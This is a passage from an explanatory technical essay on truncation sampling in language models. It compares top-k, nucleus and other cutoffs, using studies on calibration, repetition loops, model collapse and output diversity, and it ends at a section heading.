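Training a model on inserted mistakes doesn't seem to teach it to correct its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that such training failed even when the examples covered the plausible errors. It describes reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes, as the dominant method.

Reinforcement learning can preserve stray tokens when the model recovers from them. The reasoning around the gibberish tokens in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* mostly continued as if they weren't there. The report defines gibberish as brief and recoverable, so its examples can't show how often recovery fails. But when a solution recovers and reaches the right answer, it earns a reward that reinforces the stray token along with everything else. In the worst-affected version of the model, 19.9% of responses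 contained flagged tokens. Dropping every token less than a hundred-thousandth as probable as the top one cut that to 0.1%.

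## What makes a cutoff too strict or too loose

A cutoff is too strict when it removes tokens that could acceptably come next, and too loose when it keeps tokens that could not. Hewitt and colleagues combined the two errors in one measure for a single step:

$$\text{error} = \beta_{\text{var}} \sum_{\substack{v \text{ in the support,}\\ \text{removed}}} p^*(v) \;+\; \beta_{\text{sup}} \sum_{\substack{v \text{ outside the support,}\\ \text{kept}}} q(v)$$

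The first sum uses the true distribution $p^*$ and gives the share of real continuations that the decoder can no longer write. The second uses the renormalised distribution $q$ and gives the chance of drawing a token outside the support of $p^*$. The user chooses each weight $\beta$. The measure does not count errors in the relative probabilities of acceptable tokens that stay in the pool.

The task affects the support as well as the weights. A story can fail by being bland or incoherent, so both weights matter. After "17 × 24 =", only one answer is right, so variety has no value, but a strict cutoff can still do harm. If the model ranks the right token second, keeping only the top token removes all of the true probability, and the first sum reaches its maximum of 1.

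### Judging the three example pools

To apply the measure to PEAKED, MIDDLING and FLAT, suppose that only their leading tokens (4, 5 and 1,000 respectively) are acceptable, and that the model gives those tokens the right relative probabilities.

| Distribution | Rule | Tokens kept | True probability removed | Chance of an unacceptable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAKED | Top-p 0.95 | 1 | 3.0% | 0 |
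| PEAKED | Top-k 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.0007% |
| MIDDLING | Top-p 0.95 | about 29,170 | 0 | 7.4% |
| MIDDLING | Top-k 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.01% |
| FLAT | Top-p 0.95 | 970 | 3.0% | 0 |
| FLAT | Top-k 40 | 40 | 96% | 0 |

Top-k sampling is far too strict in FLAT, where it removes 960 of 1,000 equally good tokens. In PEAKED, 36 of the 40 tokens it keeps are unacceptable, but the decoder would almost never draw one. If the tails decayed as 1/rank instead, the chance of drawing an unacceptable token would be 0.24% in PEAKED and 2.9% in MIDDLING. A fixed *k* is therefore too loose when few tokens are acceptable and the ones ranked just below them still have noticeable probability.

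Nucleus sampling does worst on MIDDLING. The chance of an unacceptable token stays at 7.4% even with a decaying tail, because the decoder must take 0.07 of the probability from the tail whatever the tail's shape. Lowering *p* to 0.85 would leave four tokens, all acceptable, but remove 2.3% of the true probability. The looser setting is better only if losing acceptable text is more than three times as bad as writing unacceptable text.

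Whether a cutoff is too strict or too loose also depends on the task. With PEAKED, a pool of one is too strict if the four leading tokens are all reasonable ways to continue a story. But if the top token is the answer to a sum and the other three are wrong, a pool of one is exactly right, and top-k sampling gives a wrong answer 3% of the time.

### When the top token falls just short

A nucleus can grow suddenly when the top token's probability drops below the threshold. If the top token of PEAKED falls from 0.96 to 0.94 while *p* stays at 0.95, the decoder must add tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.01. The number of tokens this takes depends on how the other 0.06 is distributed.

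| Distribution of the other 0.06 | Tokens kept | Chance of drawing a token other than the top one |
|---|---|---|
| Three tokens at 0.01, the rest in the tail | 2 | 1.1% |
| In proportion to 1/rank | 9 | 1.1% |
| Equal shares for all other tokens | 8,335 | 1.1% |

If the top token had a probability of 0.96, the pool would contain only that token in all three cases. A fall of two percentage points in that probability can therefore add one token or more than 8,000, depending on whether any other token has a relatively high probability.

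The chance of drawing one of the added tokens changes much less abruptly. If the leading tokens have a total probability *h* below *p*, and the tokens after them are tiny, the decoder picks a token outside the leading group with probability of about 1 − *h*/*p*. At *p* = 0.95, this is 1% when *h* is 0.94, 5% when *h* is 0.90 and 16% when *h* is 0.80. Full sampling would give 6%, 10% and 20%. Nucleus sampling therefore removes most of the tail's probability when *h* is close to *p*, but only about a fifth of it when *h* is 0.80.

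### The case that nucleus sampling is too strict

Hewitt and colleagues found that nucleus sampling removes too many tokens when entropy is low. GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document that opens with "Donald", so a nucleus at 0.95 contains only that token. After "My name", only "is" remains, although "was" and "'s" are also good continuations. At this setting, the rule can remove a token with a probability of almost 5%, which is about 2,500 times the uniform probability over a 50,000-token vocabulary. Under the smoothing account, a token that probable must belong to the support.

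Hewitt and colleagues wrote these two prompts and four others to examine individual decisions. A third prompt repeated the phrase "The feeling!" several times, and nucleus sampling could only continue the repetition. A fourth listed countries with their capitals. The nucleus held only the correct capital, while epsilon and eta sampling, which discard tokens below a minimum probability, also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. The researchers concluded that nucleus sampling may be better for answering questions.

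"Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing" groups GPT-2 XL's distributions by entropy and measures how much entropy remains after each rule is applied. Among settings that changed the distributions by the same amount on average, nucleus sampling cut low-entropy distributions much more heavily than epsilon or eta sampling did. The comparison shows where nucleus sampling cuts more, but not whether the tokens it removed were acceptable.

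By Hewitt and colleagues' own measure, little is lost at a single step where one token is very probable. If GPT-2's probabilities are right, "Trump" follows "Donald" in 96% of cases, and nucleus sampling excludes the other 4%. The effect can be larger when a text starts repeating itself. In a test with the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies, Hewitt and colleagues repeated the last three tokens five more times and let the models continue. GPT-2 Large stayed in the loop in 47% of completions with nucleus sampling and 26% with eta sampling. For GPT-2 XL, the rates were 27% and 12%. They suspect that the token continuing the loop becomes so probable that it is the only one left in the nucleus.

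### Does a 90% nucleus contain the true token 90% of the time?

If a model's probabilities matched real text, a nucleus at *p* = 0.9 would contain the writer's actual next token at least 90% of the time. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested this on OPT models from Meta, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They collected 245,923 next-token distributions from 10,000 sentences of English Wikipedia and divided them by entropy into ten equal groups.

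The nucleus fell short of the 90% target, and the 350-million-parameter model examined most closely was overconfident in every entropy group. The overconfidence was worst at low entropy, where the model tended to give a few function words, such as articles and prepositions, nearly all the probability when real text was more varied. This supports the view that the nucleus is too strict at very peaked steps, since writers chose the discarded tokens more often than the model predicted. Calibration was also slightly worse in larger models.

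Correcting the problem barely changed the generated text's scores on two automatic measures. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each entropy group its own threshold, set so that the nucleus would contain the true token 90% of the time. In continuations of 1,000 web documents, replacing the usual threshold with these raised the MAUVE score from 0.920 to 0.933 and lowered BERTScore from 0.843 to 0.840.

In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) partially replicated this result and found a smaller average shortfall. With a target of 90% coverage on 1,000 sentences of web text, the ordinary nucleus contained the true token 89.1% of the time for OPT-350M and 89.5% for OPT-1.3B. When they grouped predictions by nucleus size, coverage in the worst group was 71% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger, although some of the 75 groups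 may have held very few predictions.

Results were less reassuring in their translation tests, where coverage was 92–93% for a model with 400 million parameters, but 83% from German to English and 80% from Japanese to English for a 1.2-billion-parameter version. Setting a threshold for each entropy group, as Ravfogel and colleagues had proposed, raised coverage above 99% in every test, but the resulting pools contained about 90% or more of the vocabulary, which makes the cutoff almost useless.

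The closest evidence on newer models is Garcés Arias and colleagues' average over five models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, which shows only slight overconfidence at *p* = 0.9. This average could hide a larger problem at low entropy, but the evidence for such a problem still comes mainly from OPT.

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) reports a much larger gap for Gemma-2B. Including the first token of the correct answer to 90% of reading-comprehension questions took a threshold of 0.985 and an average pool of 847 tokens. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that an average of 3,247 tokens had a probability above 0.00001, and that all the tokens below rank 1,000 together held only 0.031% of the probability. If the first figure is right, those tokens held at least 2.2%.

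Two studies using multiple-choice tests suggest that models trained to follow instructions are still overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The tuned versions answered more accurately, but their probabilities were less reliable. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer label whatever the question, though Mistral models were a notable exception. The nucleus then contains one token whether the model is right or wrong. Both studies measured probabilities over answer options, so they don't measure the coverage of a nucleus in ordinary text.

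### The case that nucleus sampling is too loose

*Top-b* (Halder and Dabre, 2026) makes the opposite criticism, that a threshold such as 0.9 is too permissive at low-entropy steps because the remaining 0.1 of probability may consist of thousands of distracting tokens. But nucleus sampling discards that remaining 0.1. A distracting token stays in the pool only if the more probable tokens add up to less than 0.9, which can't happen when the top token alone has a probability above 0.9.

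The distributions in their examples are much flatter than those in the opposing argument. The table compares their examples with those of Hewitt and colleagues and with an illustration from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that assumes a confident model.

| Text so far | Top token | Its probability | *p* | Tokens kept | Chance of another token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 + 2 =" | 4 | 99% | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
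| "Donald" | Trump | 96% | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | Hewitt and colleagues |
| "My name" | is | 96% | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | Hewitt and colleagues |
| "The battle that ensued" | was | 46% | 0.9 | 44 | 49% | Halder and Dabre |
| "2+2=" | 4 | 40% | 0.9 | 14 | 56% | Halder and Dabre |

Halder and Dabre label their two examples low-entropy, but the top token has less than half the probability in both. For "2+2=", the three probabilities they list imply an entropy of at least 2.6 bits, equivalent to six equally likely options. When people call arithmetic a low-entropy task, they usually mean that the answer is nearly certain, which is far from true here.

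The two criticisms therefore apply to different steps. When the top token's probability reaches *p*, nucleus sampling keeps only that token, which can be too strict but can't add a wrong alternative. If the probability is below *p*, at 0.4 or 0.8 for example, the decoder has to add other tokens and can be too loose. Entropy alone doesn't cleanly separate the two cases, because many low-probability tokens can raise it even when one token dominates.

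Whether a pool is too loose also depends on which of its tokens are acceptable. After "2+2=", nucleus sampling draws "5" about 17% of the time, which is an error if the user wants the sum. After "The battle that ensued", the runners-up "left" and "between" can both continue a good sentence, so a pool of 44 tokens isn't evidence of a mistake. Halder and Dabre treat it as excessive because their own rule keeps only "was", but for a story that stricter rule may well be the worse choice.

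### Counting tokens instead of probability

Nucleus sampling can look worse when judged by a count of tokens than by a sum of their probabilities. In *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024) arranged sentences from about 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles in a tree that shows which words follow each opening. For each of 593 openings, they defined the ideal pool as the smallest group of top-ranked tokens that includes every continuation of that opening in the tree.

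They then scored each rule by comparing the size of its pool with the ideal size. Recall is the share of the ideal size that the pool reaches, up to 1. Risk is the excess size divided by the ideal size, so a pool three times the ideal size has a risk of 2. To compare the rules fairly, they adjusted each one until all had the same average risk. The table gives the results for Llama-3-70B.

| Average risk | *k* | Recall, top-k | *p* | Recall, top-p |
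|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 15 | 173 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

Nucleus sampling kept less of the ideal pool at every risk level, and its risk varied about four times as much between openings. A likely reason is the sudden growth in pool size described above. A few openings where the nucleus extends into the tail can add thousands of tokens and dominate the average, so *p* has to be very low to compensate. Results differed for Llama-2-70B, where nucleus sampling kept more of the ideal pool at the two higher risk levels.

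Zhou and colleagues chose to count tokens because a user can change the probabilities by adjusting the temperature. The drawback is that a token with a probability of one in a million adds as much to the measured risk as one with a probability of one in a hundred. The measure by Hewitt and colleagues is closer to what a reader would notice, since it reflects how often the decoder draws an unacceptable token. But the count reveals a problem with the claim that the nucleus adapts to the context, because the size of the nucleus often doesn't follow the number of acceptable tokens. Zhou and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between entropy and the ideal cutoff, so using entropy to set the cutoff wouldn't be enough to correct this.

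### When one cutoff makes both errors

Moving a cutoff can trade one error for the other, but no cutoff can remove both if unacceptable tokens rank above acceptable ones, as "Sw" did above "Hanson" after "Taylor". In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in current models. In one test, they had Qwen3.5-35B write a short story beginning with "In". They forced a particular next token, let the model finish the story greedily and had a language model score the result out of 10. They counted the token as valid if the text scored at least 9.

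| Rank | Next token | Opening of the story | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Obsidian | In Obsidian City | 10 |
| 208 | eeded | Ineeded to write a story | 7 |
| 507 | ebriated | Inebriated by the scent of rain | 10 |
| 23,606 | gone | In gone, the clock struck thirteen | 7 |
| 35,007 | Darth | In Darth Vader's castle | 10 |

Top-k sampling with k = 40 would discard all five tokens. A pool large enough to include "Obsidian" and "ebriated" would also include "eeded". The labels are approximate because the automated judge agreed with people about 81% of the time, and the model can sometimes turn an odd token into a good sentence. Across nine model sizes, larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better, but this comparison used just three prompts and positions.

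To tell whether a model had ranked tokens badly or the cutoff was in the wrong place, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used tasks with a known set of right answers. At each step, their ideal cutoff kept as many of the top-ranked tokens as there were valid tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, this cutoff kept every valid token and no invalid ones, so the ranking was correct. But top-k, top-p and min-p misplaced the cutoff at every setting tried. When models had to produce random numbers with a limit on their sum, even the ideal cutoff kept some invalid tokens and dropped valid ones, because the models had ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

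## Open-ended text and the cost of cutting too much

A reader of a single story can't tell which words the decoder removed, because the words that stayed were reasonable too. The loss becomes visible across many stories. Suppose a story is about to name its main character, and the model has 1,000 acceptable names, each one token long, with probabilities proportional to 1/rank.

| Rule | Names that can appear | Stories using the top name | Different names expected in 100 stories |
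|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 1,000 | 13% | 63 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 473 | 15% | 57 |
| Top-k 40 | 40 | 23% | 28 |

Top-k sampling discards names that the model would otherwise have used in 43% of stories, so those names never appear, however many stories are generated. Nucleus sampling discards much less in this example because the nucleus expands when many tokens are plausible.

Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation may stop models from talking about topics and names that are already rare. They also say that if a rare word appears only because of smoothing, the model will probably write badly about it afterwards, which is a reason to accept some of this loss. But in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, about one in 11 of the tokens that human writers chose lay outside the nucleus at *p* = 0.9, so nucleus sampling would have discarded them.

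### Repetition within a passage

A strict cutoff also makes individual passages more repetitive. In *Decoding Decoded*, Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024) had seven open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, continue 5,261 passages of news, Wikipedia and fiction by 256 tokens each. They scored diversity by multiplying the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences in a passage, so repetition lowers the score. They also computed MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text, and each passage's average log probability under a separate model, OPT. Here are some of their averages.

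| Setting | Diversity | MAUVE | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 3 | 50.0 | 72.8 | −1.41 |
| Top-k 10 | 77.1 | 85.8 | −1.90 |
| Top-k 50 | 79.9 | 85.3 | −2.23 |
| Top-p 0.6 | 46.7 | 73.0 | −1.36 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 74.5 | 85.8 | −1.78 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 87.6 | 90.1 | −2.21 |
| No cutoff | 93.3 | 91.2 | −3.07 |
| Human text | 93.3 | 100 | −2.74 |

Top-k sampling with k = 50 and nucleus (top-p) sampling with p = 0.95 produce about equally predictable text, but nucleus sampling keeps more variety. This fits the argument that keeping a fixed number of tokens excludes too many when many are plausible.

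Full sampling does surprisingly well here. It matches human text in diversity and comes closest to it on the other two measures. Holtzman and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-2 Large, whose full samples were much further from human perplexity than its nucleus samples. The combined score in *Decoding Decoded* is still higher for a nucleus of 0.95 than for full sampling (85.3 to 83.3), but that score increases with predictability even when human text is less predictable. These results are averages of automatic measures, which could hide a few incoherent passages.

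### Two tests with GPT-2

The repetition test by Hewitt and colleagues, described earlier, measures whether a model can get out of a loop already started in its prompt, such as "and media proprietor" repeated after an introduction to Jay-Z. Each GPT-2 model wrote five completions of up to 512 words per prompt. The researchers counted a completion as repetitive if the model's average loss on it was below 1, which means the text was very predictable to the model.

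| Completions that kept repeating | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 54% | 61% | 47% | 27% |
| Eta sampling | 37% | 40% | 26% | 12% |

Eta sampling keeps more alternatives than nucleus sampling when one token has most of the probability. The gap between the two methods is large and appears at every model size, which is good evidence that nucleus sampling makes loops harder to leave. But the test has no results for sampling from the full distribution, so it can't show how much truncation contributes to repetition. It also doesn't measure how often loops start in ordinary text.

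In a separate study, the researchers asked people to judge long documents generated by GPT-2 Large. Because reading 900 tokens or more is demanding, each person saw only the 35-token opening and the last 70 tokens of two versions, and chose the ending more likely to belong to the same document as the opening. People preferred eta sampling in 159 judgments and nucleus sampling in 118, or 53% to 40%, and rated the endings equal in 17. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0138).

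Readers therefore noticed some benefit, but the study doesn't show what caused it. Eta sampling differs from nucleus sampling when the distribution is flat as well as when it is peaked, and an ending can seem wrong for reasons other than repetition. Judging the endings was also hard. In a smaller comparison, people preferred the real ending to the nucleus-sampled one by only 56 judgments to 43.

### How a cutoff locks a loop

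*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) works out exactly when nucleus sampling prevents a text that has already repeated a phrase several times from ever escaping the loop.

1. While the loop continues, each new token is known in advance, so the text before every step is known too. The model gives the repeated token some probability *q* at that step.
2. The chance that the loop survives is the product of the probabilities with which the decoder picks the repeated token at each step.
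3. Under full sampling, those probabilities are the values of *q*. They are always below 1, because every other token has a positive probability. Each step therefore offers a way out.
4. Under nucleus sampling with *p* above 0.5, a repeated token whose *q* reaches *p* fills the nucleus alone. The decoder removes everything else, including the token that would end the text, and renormalisation raises the repeated token's probability to exactly 1.
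5. If this happens at every token of the phrase, the decoder must write the whole phrase again. If it stays true in later repetitions, only the length limit can stop the loop.

If *q* is even slightly below *p*, the nucleus has to include at least one other token, so sampling can still choose a different one.

The next table gives the chance that a loop of a ten-token phrase continues for ten more repetitions. It assumes that *q* is the same at all 100 steps and that the other tokens have tiny probabilities.

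| *q* at every step | Full sampling | Top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| 0.94 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 0.96 | 1.7% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 100% |

Truncation matters most in the middle of this range. When *q* is 0.96, full sampling almost always escapes the loop, while nucleus sampling never does. At 0.999, the loop will probably continue under either rule.

In practice *q* rises as the phrase recurs. Chen and Wang measured this in 11 instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by repeating English and Chinese sentences, dialogue lines and pieces of code up to 200 times. Half of the sentences had *q* of at least 0.9 at every token after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model. At *p* = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the tested phrases were locked throughout the last ten repetitions, compared with none under full sampling.

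### Temperature and penalties

Lowering the temperature before truncation makes locking easier. A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds of the repeated token against a single alternative to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A probability of 0.823, or odds of about 4.65 to 1, becomes 0.9, or 9 to 1, which is enough to lock when *p* = 0.9. If several alternatives share the remaining probability, the repeated token can lock at an even lower original probability, since each alternative shrinks separately.

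If the decoder truncates before applying temperature, as llama.cpp does by default, the threshold stays at 0.9. Chen and Wang report that Hugging Face's transformers library applies temperature first by default.

Software often discourages loops by subtracting a penalty from the logits of tokens that have already appeared, but a fixed penalty doesn't guarantee an exit. With *p* = 0.9 and no penalty, a lock is guaranteed once *q* reaches 0.9. Subtracting 1 from the loop token's logit raises that threshold to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945. In many loops, *q* exceeds even these values. Chen and Wang's penalty triples each time the same continuation recurs, so it eventually exceeds the loop token's logit advantage. Used alone, it left one of 1,800 lists, tables and other structured texts looping to the length limit.

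### How often loops lock in ordinary writing

The same models rarely looped when writing free prose. Chen and Wang used the developers' recommended settings and found loops in none of Qwen3-4B's responses to prose prompts and in 7.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's. For structured output, such as tables and JSON records, the rates were 21% for Qwen3-4B and 16% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A loop can also run to the limit, here 3,000 tokens, without being locked. The table shows how many of 360 structured responses did so.

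| Settings | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6, recommended cutoffs | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no cutoff | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no cutoff | 24 | 0 |

Removing the cutoff helped a little, and raising the temperature to 1 helped much more. Truncation does remove the tokens that would end a loop, as the proof shows, but a low temperature can make those tokens so improbable that most of these loops would have continued anyway. For a short story, the loss of variety is probably a bigger problem than being unable to leave a loop.

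### When truncated text becomes training data

Developers train models partly on text generated by other models, so a cutoff used to generate that text can also affect the next model. If the training text never contains some continuations, the next model is likely to assign them very little probability.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, analysed a very simple learner that memorises the answer to each item it has seen and gets every other item wrong. In the real world, the item ranked *i* occurs with probability proportional to $1/i^{\beta}$. The training data come from a generator that leaves out every item below rank *k*. After *n* examples, the error rate is, up to constant factors,

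$$E \approx n^{-(1-1/\beta)} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

More data shrinks only the first term. With β = 1.5 and *k* = 1,000, the missing items account for 2.4% of real cases, so the learner's error can't fall below that, and extra data helps little after roughly $k^{\beta}$, or 32,000, examples. Halving this minimum error would require a generator that covers four times as many items.

Mixing in real data removes the floor on the error. If 2% of the examples come from the original distribution, the model predicts that the error starts falling again after about $k^{\beta}/0.02$, or 1.6 million, examples. Dohmatob and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeatedly fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on its own continuations of Wikipedia text, generated with *p* = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9. Each generation of data was less useful than the one before, and mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced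 the damage.

Even under full sampling, with no cutoff, a generator omits the rarest items in the tail because they don't appear in its finite training sample. The Llama 2 experiment also lowered the temperature, so its results don't isolate the effect of *p*.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared decoding rules directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and SmolLM2, a newer model with 360 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. Then, in each of nine rounds, they trained the original model on continuations generated by the previous round's model. The diversity score in this table again falls when passages repeat themselves (human text scores 88.8), and perplexity is measured on real text that the models hadn't seen.

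| Model | Rule | Diversity, start | Diversity, end | Perplexity, start | Perplexity, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | Full sampling | 90.8 | 91.6 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| SmolLM2 | Top-p 0.95 | 87.4 | 47.4 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SmolLM2 | Top-k 50 | 82.6 | 57.4 | 13.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-2 | Full sampling | 94.9 | 99.8 | 29.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-2 | Top-p 0.95 | 92.3 | 86.7 | 29.3 | 49.0 |
| GPT-2 | Top-k 50 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 29.3 | 48.4 |

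For SmolLM2, a cutoff of only 5% per step nearly halved diversity over nine rounds, while full sampling did almost no harm. For GPT-2, full sampling was the most damaging of the three. Its text became more varied than human writing but barely resembled it, and its MAUVE score fell from 90 to 7.

A likely explanation is that GPT-2's tail contains more errors, which full sampling passes on to the next model. If so, truncation helps a model with a poor tail and harms one with a good tail, though two small models are weak evidence for a general rule. Sampling at temperature 0.9 without a cutoff, which sharpens the distribution instead of truncating it, was worse for diversity than either truncation rule, ending at about 25 for both models.

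Training a model on text sampled with a cutoff, so that it learns to leave out the tail, can also be useful. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems from a model, using a chosen temperature and cutoff, and fine-tuned the same model on the solutions without checking whether they were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct then solved 55.3% of the problems in a coding test, up from 42.4%. The share it solved within five attempts rose more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so its solutions don't seem to have become more alike. In a separate set of runs, the best run with a cutoff beat every run without one.

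This was a single round of training, compared with nine in the experiment by Drayson and colleagues. The best of those truncated runs used a temperature of 2 with *k* = 10, which makes the probabilities of the ten leading tokens more even and removes the rest. The goal was also different, since a program has to work and a story benefits from being unlike other stories.

### How much variety a looser cutoff can restore

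Most of the experiments above that found large effects used models that simply continue text. But most people use post-trained models, and post-training often concentrates probability on fewer answers (a later section explains how). If a model assigns little probability to an unusual plot, letting it sample from more tokens may not produce one.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested this most directly. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with two short human stories, and had ten models each write two stories per prompt. Given one story, a judge decided which of two others was more similar in theme, events and outcome. A writer's self-similarity is how often the judge picked that writer's other story over a competitor's. This rate was 80–90% for most of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2,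 and 31% for people.

Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because the two human stories had different authors while the two model stories came from the same model. Two stories by a single novelist might also score well above 31%. But stories from different models resembled each other as well. When human readers compared a model's story with one by a person and one by another model, they judged the other model's story closer 91% of the time.

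The researchers then tested three versions of OLMo 3 7B, taken after successive stages of post-training, at every combination of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1 and four values of *p* (0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1). Changing *p* had no consistent effect on any version. Temperature clearly affected only the earliest one, which had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences or rewards. At *p* = 0.9, its self-similarity fell from 99.2% at temperature 0.2 to 76.9% at temperature 1.

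This supports the view that the cutoff does little to make post-trained models' plots similar, at least for *p* between 0.85 and 1. It doesn't cover very strict settings such as *k* = 10. It also provides little evidence about rare words and names. The judges were told to ignore names, locations and wording, so the cutoff could remove all the names in the opening example without changing these scores.

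*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from 100 open-ended questions. Even at temperature 2 with *p* = 1, a model's answers to the same question usually had an average similarity above 0.8, which the paper took to mean that the most permissive sampling still fails to produce variety. But the experiment also applied a substantial cutoff, min-p at 0.1, which removes every token less than a tenth as probable as the top one. This excluded tokens whose original probability was less than a hundredth of the top token's if temperature was applied first, or less than a tenth if min-p was.

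Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, also object to the baseline of answers to unrelated questions, because any two answers to the same question will look similar by comparison. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety, so retraining isn't the only remedy. They leave open how serious the problem is.

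*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) varied the temperature instead of the cutoff. An ordinary instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.2 produced less varied stories than a version trained for diversity did at 0.8. For the trained version, a higher temperature slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone but hardly changed the range of genres. This suggests that sampling settings can affect details more easily than the kind of story a model tells.

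Base models can write more varied text than post-trained models, but some of that extra variety consists of poor answers. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) reports that base Qwen models wrote comments on news stories with a much wider range of meanings than instruction-tuned ones. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), however, post-trained models scored higher in creative writing, argument and brainstorming when the measure of variety took quality into account.

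Loosening the sampling too far also harms the output. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports that, with nucleus sampling, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's win rate on a test of general instructions fell by 34% when the temperature rose from 1 to 2. This result is more relevant to high temperatures than to high values of *p*. At temperature 1, raising *p* from 0.95 to 1 restores at most 5% of the probability at each step, whereas doubling the temperature can move far more of it into the tail.

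## Arithmetic and logical steps and the cost of cutting too little

A story can absorb an odd word, but a wrong digit in a calculation can ruin everything that follows. This is the basis for the claim that fixed cutoffs are too loose for arithmetic and logic. The argument has four premises:

1. At such a step, only one token is right.
2. The model is confident, so that token has most of the probability.
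3. A fixed cutoff still leaves wrong tokens in the pool.
4. Drawing a wrong token spoils the answer.

Premises 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together under nucleus sampling, because wrong tokens enter the pool only when the model's confidence is below *p*. Both can hold under top-k sampling with *k* = 40, because the pool always has 39 other tokens.

### The chance of drawing a wrong token

Suppose only the top token is right in PEAKED and MIDDLING, where its probability is 0.96 and 0.80, respectively. The last column uses the earlier accumulation formula, which treats the steps as independent.

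| Distribution | Rule | Wrong token at one step | At least one in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEAKED | No cutoff | 4% | 56% |
| PEAKED | Top-k 40 | 3% | 46% |
| PEAKED | Top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| MIDDLING | No cutoff | 20% | 99% |
| MIDDLING | Top-k 40 | 9% | 85% |
| MIDDLING | Top-p 0.95 | 16% | 97% |

Nucleus sampling is perfect on PEAKED and worse than top-k on MIDDLING. But neither rule does worse than having no cutoff as long as the right token stays in the pool, because renormalisation raises that token's probability and so lowers the total chance of a wrong one. A loose cutoff only fails to remove errors that the model would have made anyway.

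Any *p* of 0.80 or less would remove every wrong token from MIDDLING. But the same setting would also apply when the model chooses a character's name, where it could discard up to a fifth of the probability.

### How confident the model really is

Most tokens in a worked solution are not answers. After finishing a calculation, a model can acceptably continue with "So", "Therefore" or a line break. Premise 1 therefore applies to a minority of steps, even in mathematics.

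Premise 2 fails in Halder and Dabre's "2+2=" example, where Gemma 3 4B gave "4" a probability of only 0.40. It gave "5" a probability of 0.16, perhaps partly because people quote "2+2=5" as an example of a falsehood. The example shows what happens when a model is unsure, which is a different problem from the one in the argument.

A model's confidence can also vary for the same question. In one experiment, *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* hid labelled values in novels and asked models to look them up. The entropy of the answer's first token rose from 0.03 bits with 8,000 tokens of text to 0.53 bits with a million. At temperature 1, the models found about the same share of values with all the sampling rules at every length. At temperature 1.5 and a million tokens, they found 59% with nucleus sampling and 78% with P-less, a much stricter rule that usually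 leaves one token in the pool.

In stories that ten models wrote at temperature 1, a nucleus with *p* = 0.9 contained only one token at 46% of steps. Mathematical solutions are probably more predictable than stories. Ko and colleagues found that lower-ranked tokens made up only 3–5% of the solutions in three models, although the recommended settings already favoured top-ranked tokens.

### The Top-b experiments

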